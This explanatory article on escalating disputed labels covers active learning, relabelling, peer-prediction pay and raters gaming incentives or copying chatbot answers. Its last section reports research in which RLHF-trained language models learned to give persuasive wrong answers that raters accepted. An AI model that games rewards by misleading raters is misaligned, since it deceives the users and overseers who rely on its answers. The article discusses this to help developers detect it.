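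With these two signals, the system could accept about 55% of the unanimous answers, with an error rate of 9.0% among those accepted. By these figures, about 19% of the answers it withheld were wrong. A clinician reviewing the withheld answers would find errors only 1.4 times as often as in a random sample of unanimous answers, so the signals help but can't replace random audits.

Model answers can also help find labeling errors that all the human annotators made. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reused three models' existing answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every usable answer was the same and contradicted the answer key. Listing these possible errors takes little work, but a person still has to check them because models often share mistakes.

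### Buying the labels that teach a model most

Developers usually want a better model more than a perfect dataset. Active learning is the study of which labels to buy to improve a model the most for the money. In query by committee, one of its older methods, developers train several models on the existing labels and buy new labels for the items on which the models disagree.

Suppose the models must learn the age at which a person counts as a senior citizen, and the only labelled people are 50 and 80. Models with different cutoffs between those ages all agree about someone who is 30, so a label for that person would rule out none of the cutoffs. They disagree about someone who is 65, so a label for that person would rule out many. The vote-entropy score that He and colleagues used for tutoring utterances comes from a 1999 paper in this tradition by Argamon-Engelson and Dagan.

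The models in the committee disagree because they were trained on too few labels, and another reliable label reduces their disagreement. But people who disagree about a comment may already know everything relevant. A method that works well for choosing among unlabelled items can therefore fail when a developer applies it to human votes.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, showed such a failure even where every item had a right answer. They simulated raters who were right 60% of the time on 12 datasets with known labels. Collecting extra labels for the items whose labels had the highest entropy worked at first, but eventually did worse than giving every item the same number of labels.

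If 600 of these raters choose one label and 400 choose the other, the majority is almost certainly right, but the entropy is 0.97, close to its maximum. The entropy is 0 when an item has only three labels and they all agree, even though that label is right only 77% of the time when both labels are equally common. The procedure therefore kept buying labels for a few items whose answers were already clear, and never bought more for the items that raters had unanimously mislabeled.

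Sheng and colleagues replaced entropy with an estimate of the chance that most raters would choose the other label. The estimate initially treats every possible split of opinion as equally likely. The chance is 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after a 3–0 vote and practically zero after 600 to 400. A unanimous item can then get another label once the closer votes are settled. Models trained on labels collected this way averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of labels. Combining the estimate with the model's own uncertainty raised this to 79.5%.

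### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

Labeling a comment a second time costs as much as labeling a new one. A second label may make that comment's label more accurate, but the same money could buy a label for a new comment, which may contain something the model hasn't seen.

New items are sometimes expensive to find or prepare. Sheng and colleagues tested a case where preparing an item cost three times as much as labelling it and raters were again right 60% of the time. Five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

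Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, compared the two options when new items cost nothing beyond their labels. With simulated raters who were right 55% of the time, relabelling produced a better model on only five of 12 datasets. Three factors affected the result:

- **The model's flexibility.** A model that must choose a single cutoff age for senior citizens can ignore a few wrong labels. A model that can draw boundaries anywhere may learn each wrong label as an exception, so it benefits more from relabelling. All five datasets on which relabelling won had at least 100 features, which gave the model more ways to fit mistakes.
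- **The raters' accuracy.** Three votes instead of one improve a label by at most about ten percentage points, when each rater is right roughly 79% of the time. Better raters leave less to correct, and the votes of worse raters add less information.
- **The budget.** In one simulation with raters who were right 75% of the time, relabelling was better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. With more data than that, the model could learn the right pattern despite the wrong labels.

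The choice can also differ from item to item. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) showed in *Re-Active Learning* that the common method of buying a label for the item the model is least certain about can get stuck when relabeling is allowed. If the method picks an item near the model's decision boundary and gets the same label as before, the model doesn't change, so that item remains the most uncertain and the method picks it again.

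Their solution, impact sampling, retrains the model as if it had received each possible label for an item and counts how many predictions change. It then buys the label with the largest potential effect. If an item already has two matching labels, one more vote can't overturn them, so the method divides the effect by the number of votes needed to overturn them. On 2,000 sentences with real crowd labels, impact sampling produced a significantly better model than the methods it was compared with, but on a set of galaxy photographs its lead was not significant. It also took about 26 seconds to choose each sentence, roughly as long as a person would need to label it.

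These experiments used small classifiers, so their exact thresholds probably don't carry over to language models. A more recent result also favours new items for some purposes. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a panel of raters would vote on an item after seeing some of their votes. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction penalty by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221, and the benefit declined similarly on two other datasets. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant in 14.

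Test sets need more raters per item than this suggests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the tendency of the same rater to behave similarly across items. This raised the best number of raters per item for reliably comparing two models from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. A developer who ignores individual raters' habits could mistake the preferences of a few people for a difference between models.

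### Disputes that absorb review

A disagreement trigger works worst on items with no right answer. They stay near the top of the queue however many people review them, and the extra reviews don't make their labels more reliable.

In *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues had workers label tweets about a 2016 American presidential debate as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. Workers disagreed about one tweet whose writer couldn't take either candidate seriously until the moderator asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich. An eighth worker probably wouldn't know anything about this tweet that the first seven didn't.

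Räbiger and colleagues counted a tweet as disputed if no label received more than half of the votes. Doubling the votes from four to eight reduced the share of disputed tweets only from 33% to 28%. The extra votes also did not improve a model trained on the labels, whose AUC was 0.58 with four votes and 0.57 with eight. The training experiment used only 174 tweets, so it could have missed a small benefit.

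The researchers suggest setting disputed tweets aside because their model's AUC fell by up to 8% when such tweets made up half of the data. That comparison is less convincing, since the test data also included disputed tweets. A model would score lower on harder tweets even if training on them had done no harm.

Two of the researchers also read all 3,500 tweets. They judged 327 of the 1,106 disputed tweets to be straightforward, and 295 of the 2,394 undisputed ones to be ambiguous. Using disagreement in the votes to choose tweets for review would therefore have included many straightforward tweets and missed many ambiguous ones.

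### Learning to defer to an expert

A system can instead learn from the items themselves when to consult an expert, a method called learning to defer. Lin and colleagues' 2016 paper describes an early version from 2015, in which Zhang and Chaudhuri trained a classifier to predict which items a cheap labeller and an expert would label differently, and asked the expert only about those. Such a classifier needs examples labelled by both, which a random audit can supply. Unlike a disagreement trigger, it can send an item to the expert even when all the cheap labellers agree.

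The 10,000 invented comments show how much this could save:

| Comments | Number | Majority label is right | Change in accuracy if the expert decides | Cost per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unanimous | 6,860 | 99.99% | −5 points | No gain |
| Easy, split | 1,140 | 95% | 0 | No gain |
| Hard, split | 1,440 | 40% | +55 points | $36 |
| Hard, unanimous | 560 | 23% | +72 points | $28 |

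Using disagreement as the trigger puts $22,800 into easy splits, where the expert is no more accurate than the majority. It also misses the hard unanimous comments, where expert review improves accuracy most for the money. A classifier that recognised every hard comment would send only those 2,000 to the expert. The total cost would fall from $66,600 to $55,000, and 98.4% of the labels would be right. The expert alone would be less accurate, because the crowd's vote is right 99.3% of the time on easy comments.

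Real systems can't separate easy from hard items this cleanly. Räbiger and colleagues' predictor of disputes reached an AUC of only 0.61 even with more training data, while Raghu and colleagues' model for retinal photographs reached 78.1%. An imperfect classifier can still be worthwhile if it costs little to run.

*ACT as Human* (2025) tested a version in which an AI model labels the data, a model criticises the labels, and people review the most suspicious ones. If the AI mislabels 15% of items, people have to review at least 15% of them to correct every mistake. Reviewing only as many items as the AI had mislabelled left the trained models slightly worse, because the critic missed some errors. Adding a 10% buffer almost closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. The paper therefore recommends measuring the AI's error rate first and planning to review a somewhat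 larger share of items than that.

### When the expected gain exceeds the cost

The developer should escalate an item when *v*(*r* − *q*) > *c*, where *q* is the probability that the current label is right, *r* is the probability that the label will be right after review, *v* is the value of one more correct label, and *c* is the cost of the review.

For the hard splits, *r* − *q* is 0.55 and *c* is $20, so review pays if a correct label is worth more than about $36. For the easy splits, *r* − *q* is zero, so no value of *v* would justify a review. If a correct label is worth $50, reviewing every split produces benefits worth $39,600 but costs $51,600, a loss of $12,000. Reviewing only the hard splits produces the same benefits for $28,800.

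The cost *c* is the easiest term to measure, provided the developer includes time spent on discussion and training. The developer can estimate *q* for each type of content by having an expert check random samples of split and unanimous items.

To estimate *r*, the developer can send some items to two experts, as Cecil and Freedman did, without showing either expert the other's label. With two possible labels, independent experts who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items. Experts who share a misconception will agree more often, which makes *r* look too high. If experts agree on a class of disputes no more often than chance, the developer has no evidence that review improves those labels, and *r* may be meaningless.

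Mistakes in the reference labels distort these estimates too. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people checked the items where GPT-6 or a judge called JEV disagreed with the benchmark. Their labels shifted the accuracy comparison in GPT-6's favour by 1.7 percentage points on one task and 3.3 on another. A developer who used the original labels to decide when to consult GPT-6 would have underestimated its advantage.

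The value *v* is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the model and the kind of mistake. It also depends on the size of the dataset. Correcting a thousand labels may matter a great deal in a small dataset and hardly at all in one with millions of examples. A developer can estimate *v* by training the model with and without a batch of corrected labels and comparing the results. The router for preference data uses many such comparisons to predict the benefit of other batches.

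A review is more useful if it produces a rule that corrects other labels. In the tutoring study, the experts' reasons for 120 utterances led to about 464 more correct labels among the 4,032 test utterances. That is one more correct label for every 44 seconds of the experts' time, though they also drew on six months of earlier work.

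## How raters, users and trained models can game escalation

An escalation rule can change the labels it depends on, as it probably did at the London breast-screening centre where a panel checked every recall. People can also adjust their answers to save work, earn more or win a dispute. Training can push a model towards mistakes that reviewers never see.

### Agreeing to avoid a discussion

A rater who expects a dispute to mean extra unpaid work has a reason to give the answer others will probably give. Schaekermann and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment to remove this reason. After labelling ten texts, each worker had ten tasks in every later stage. Disputed texts counted towards the ten, and ordinary labelling tasks made up the rest, so a worker with three disputes got seven of these filler tasks. Workers earned $1 per stage, plus $2 for completing all four, however many disputes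 they had.

The researchers paid for the filler labels but didn't use them. A developer with more texts to label could train on its filler labels, so the method need not cost much. Filler tasks equalise the number of tasks better than the effort, because a disputed text also required a written comment in each round of discussion. The experiment had no group without filler tasks, so it doesn't show how many workers would otherwise have avoided disputes.

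The researchers meant the 50-cent bonus for groups that chose the correct answer, but few texts had an expert's answer, so they paid every group that agreed on either of the two labels. In a longer project, workers would soon learn that they get the bonus for agreeing on a label but not for answering "irresolvable".

The opposite problem could arise if discussions paid well. At 10 cents per label and $1 per discussion, a worker could earn more by contradicting an obvious answer. The experiment didn't test this risk. Paying the same hourly rate for labelling and discussion would remove this incentive, but workers would have less reason to work quickly.

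### When agreement becomes the target

The evidence is better on raters who want a high agreement score. In *On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment* (2015), Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov of the search company Yandex had pairs of people grade how relevant printed web pages were to search queries. The two graded each page separately on a six-point scale, then discussed any difference. If they still disagreed, a third participant acted as referee.

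In the control group, participants could win by matching their partners' first grades or by matching the grades of people who knew the topic. The researchers told another group only about matching partners, and planted two people in it who hinted that everyone should always give the same grade.

Participants called for a referee on 21% of pages in the control group and 6% in the other group. Discussion raised accuracy by ten percentage points in the control group but by less than four in the other, where the gain was not significant. Some participants admitted afterwards that they had tried to predict their partner's grade, while others blamed the cheaters and ignored the hints.

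Megorskaya and colleagues also report that agreement became a worse guide to a person's accuracy, with the correlation falling from 0.417 to 0.232. That result is weak because, with 16 people, a correlation of 0.417 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.76, and the drop nearly disappears (0.381 to 0.367) when agreement is measured with kappa. The fall in referee calls was statistically significant and matters more here because it means fewer disputes reached review. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the target from that of the planted participants.

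The researchers recommend telling raters that someone will check some of their answers against trusted ones. They think a small set of trusted answers would be enough to make raters feel watched, but they did not test how small the set could be.

Raters can also escalate too readily. When four experienced moderators replaced the ordinary referees, participants called for a moderator on 36% of pages, and the final grades were no more accurate than the control group's. The researchers concluded that participants waited for the moderator instead of working out the answer together. A developer who offers expert help should measure how often raters ask for it before setting the budget.

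### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

Suppose a developer pays raters 10 cents whenever their label matches that of another randomly chosen rater. Raters label 10% of all comments as harassment. One rater thinks the comment "Nice to see you finally learned to read" is harassment, but expects only 30% of the others to agree. That rater can expect to earn an average of 3 cents for answering honestly and 7 cents for answering "harmless."

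Paying raters for agreement encourages honest labels if they expect their own answer to be the most common one. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a rater believes there is a 70% chance that a colleague saw the same thing, so an honest answer earns the most. The incentive fails when a rater notices something most people miss, even though that rater's label is often the most useful. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that raters can also earn the maximum by all giving the same answer to everything.

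Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to make honesty the best strategy for raters when the payer doesn't know the right answers. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) proposed one called the Peer Truth Serum. It pays raters for matching another rater's answer and divides the payment by how common that answer is. Suppose the basic rate is 1 cent, 10% of answers are "harassment" and 90% are "harmless". A match on "harassment" pays 1/0.1, or 10 cents, and a match on "harmless" pays 1/0.9, or about 1.1 cents. A rater who sees harassment can therefore expect to earn more by reporting it than by answering "harmless".

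Another rule compares raters across several comments. It pays a bonus if two raters give the same answer on the same comment and subtracts a penalty if their answers to different comments match. On average, raters are paid only for agreement beyond what their usual answers would produce by chance. Kappa subtracts chance agreement in the same way. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the rule to questions with more than two answers.

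| What happens | Flat pay for a match | Peer Truth Serum | Bonus and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater honestly says "harassment" | 3.0¢ | 3.0¢ | 2.0¢ |
| The rater guesses that others will say "harmless" | 7.0¢ | 0.8¢ | −2.0¢ |
| Everyone says "harmless" without reading | 10.0¢ | 1.1¢ | 0¢ |
| Everyone says "harassment" without reading | 10.0¢ | 10.0¢ | 0¢ |

The last row shows that raters can game the Peer Truth Serum by coordinating on a rare answer, at least until the developer updates that answer's frequency, a weakness Faltings and colleagues acknowledge. The bonus and penalty cancel out for anyone who always gives the same answer, but honest work earns little under this rule. If all the raters in the example are honest, they agree on 86% of comments and would agree on 82% by chance, so they earn 0.4 cents per comment on average. The developer would have to raise the rate considerably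 to make careful reading worthwhile.

Raters can also coordinate on something easier to notice than harassment. Suppose 10% of comments contain a swear word and everyone labels exactly those as harassment. Their labels then always match on the same comment and match 82% of the time on different ones. This earns them 1.8 cents per comment, more than four times what honest raters earn. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) recommends comparing some answers with those of a trusted evaluator and paying the full amount for the rest. It shows that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction rules, even when those rules have access to more trusted answers. A developer who already has experts audit random examples could use the same audits to set pay.

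Auditing too few answers can punish honest raters for bad luck. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses contracts that pay preference raters more if their average agreement passes a threshold. Halving the chance that a diligent rater misses the bonus takes nearly four times as many audited answers.

### What people do when peer prediction pays them

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction in an online game. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid players based on how their claims compared. Under one payment rule, honest players could expect about $0.91, while players who all named the same candy got $1.20 or $1.50.

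Under rules like this, most players learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing about their candy. Other rules stopped that strategy by making identical answers less profitable, but they didn't make players honest. Most players told the truth when their pay didn't depend on other people's answers.

The game made lying unusually attractive because players repeated it 20 or 30 times with the same group, saw a summary of the others' claims, and were told they could claim either candy. Raters who label thousands of different comments without contacting each other would find it harder to coordinate, although a shared chat group could make it easier.

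Faltings and colleagues cite several studies of real tasks in which paying for agreement improved accuracy, but the possible answers in those tasks were about equally common. In their own experiment, workers counted the phones, cameras and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. There were 34, and the workers' average error was about one. When workers read that such photographs contain 60 devices on average, the error rose to 5.6. The Peer Truth Serum corrected this bias and, according to the researchers, improved accuracy by up to 80%.

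A developer who wants a simple scheme should probably pay raters a fixed rate and check some of their answers against trusted ones. Peer prediction is more useful where trusted answers are scarce and raters can't easily communicate.

### Raters who let a language model answer

Raters can save effort by asking a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with those users' work on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1.0% involved AI help. Although 68% of the workers had used AI help at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

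This is much stronger evidence than self-reports or AI-writing detectors, because the researchers could see what workers asked. However, they had no records from other chatbots, and about three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month, so the true rate among these workers could be higher.

Rates of probable AI use differ greatly between websites. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for probable AI use, based on copying, pasting and participants' own reports. Each group had only about 50 people, and some may have said they used AI without reading the question, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. These figures are shares of people, so they aren't directly comparable to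 Sehgal and colleagues' 1%, which is a share of submissions.

If the AI use were spread evenly and 1% of labels came from a chatbot, at least two of a comment's three raters would use one on only about three comments in 10,000. If 83.7% of labels came from a chatbot, at least two raters would use one on 93% of comments, and all three would on 59%. The raters would look independent, but their votes would often repeat one model's answer, and a disagreement trigger would miss that model's mistakes.

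Written answers already show this loss of variety. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. The suspected AI users' answers to a question about drones were also more alike. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI use. About a third of those 44 had noticed suspiciously similar answers from different workers.

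Labels are harder to check than written answers because "harassment" looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. About half of the affected submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study included choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Customers approved and paid for 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 that had a known payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions banned AI.

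*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the bonus-and-penalty rule to detect copied labels. The developer has a language model label the same comments, then compares raters only within groups of comments that the model labelled the same way. Among comments the model labelled harmless, a rater who copies a similar model nearly always answers "harmless". This rater matches others about as often on different comments as on the same one, so the score is close to zero. Raters score higher when they independently spot the same insult that the model missed.

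The researchers tested the score by replacing some raters in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. On chatbot preferences, the score ranked an honest rater above a cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for simple agreement and 68% for Dawid-Skene. On toxicity labels, it did so 91% of the time, only slightly more often than the ordinary bonus-and-penalty score (89%).

The method works best if the developer uses the same model as the cheaters, but the developer may not know which model that is. Some genuine raters also scored below the average cheater, so the score is better suited to choosing whose work to check than to refusing payment. Running a model on 20–50% of the examples was usually enough, so the cost is modest.

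Making AI harder to use may produce worse data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that a few people account for most AI use, and that excluding the top 5% would have cut the rate of AI use to 0.4%. They recommend judging workers by their record across many studies. But a worker with honest, unusual opinions could also get a poor record if the platform relies on agreement.

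### Users who flood the queue

If appeals are free, users whose posts are removed benefit from appealing even when the removal was correct. People can also report posts to silence their authors. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government.

Flooding an appeals queue could also crowd out honest users. Suppose a platform can review 1,000 appeals a day and receives 500 honest ones. If someone adds 4,500 worthless appeals and the platform picks cases at random, reviewers will see about 100 of the honest ones. If the original decision stands when time runs out, as it did in the queue for Meta's cross-check ranker, the other 400 honest appeals fail without a review. Combining reports about the same post into one case reduces the load, but it doesn't help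 when each appeal concerns a different post.

A fee discourages people with little at stake, whether or not they are right. Suppose an appeal costs €10. A user who values a family photo at €5 and has an 80% chance of winning would not appeal. A spammer whose account is worth €1,000 would appeal even with a 10% chance. Refunding the fee to winners would make an appeal worthwhile for the first user, who would gain €4 on average and pay €2 in fees, but it wouldn't stop the spammer.

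Courts offer some evidence about fees. The United Kingdom charged up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims from 2013 until its Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. Claims fell by about two thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees deterred many people with good cases. Online appeals involve smaller stakes, so even a small fee could have a similar effect.

A limit on the number of appeals would affect some of the most useful complainants, such as the civil society groups that won most of their disputes at Appeals Centre Europe. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded reports or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a time if they continue. Platforms must consider the proportion of unfounded complaints as well as their number, which protects groups that file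 many good ones.

Penalties based on past results still depend on the reviewers being right. If reviewers regularly misread a dialect, its speakers will lose valid appeals and look like they are abusing the process. Before suspending anyone, a platform could have a different reviewer check a few of that person's rejected appeals. This adds little work because it applies only to the small group facing a penalty.

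### Training towards mistakes that nobody reviews

Training makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that score well, including wrong answers that raters like. Suppose three raters judge each answer, and an expert correctly settles every disagreement. If each rater independently spots a clumsy mistake 60% of the time, all three miss it in 6% of cases. If they spot a persuasive mistake only 20% of the time, all three miss it in 51% of cases. The expert never sees those answers because the raters agree on them, so training rewards them.

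Raters split on 72% of the clumsy mistakes but only 48% of the persuasive ones. If training replaces clumsy mistakes with persuasive ones, raters will disagree less often and the labelling process will appear to improve. Developers therefore can't assume that fewer disputes during training mean better answers.

Training a model on an imperfect reward can make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people with limited time judged whether models' answers to reading and programming questions were correct, and they accepted more of the wrong answers after the models had been trained this way. Crowd workers also accepted more wrong answers when they read bad arguments.

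The researchers then trained models on a reward based on the correct answers, and people judged 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and people's tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect reward, which suggests that the imperfect reward was a major cause. But on the reading questions, people often chose "unsure" because this training had not improved the models' explanations.

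The study measured how individuals judged answers and didn't include an escalation system. It supports the claim that training can produce mistakes people miss, but it didn't test whether those mistakes are concentrated in examples where all raters agree, which is an inference. The remedy that worked best in the experiment, a reward based on correct answers, is unavailable for most contested examples.

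*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves. A judge model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. If the second answer raises that probability from 20% to 40%, the model that gave it scores ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but when models share a misconception, one model's mistake can also raise the probability of another's.

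A developer can look for persuasive mistakes more directly by having experts check random answers from the current model, including those that all the raters liked. The experts need more time than the raters had, and access to sources, or the same answers may persuade them too. These audits have to be repeated during training, because the model's mistakes change as it learns. At the earlier example's price of $6,000 for 300 examples, ten audits of that size would cost $60,000.
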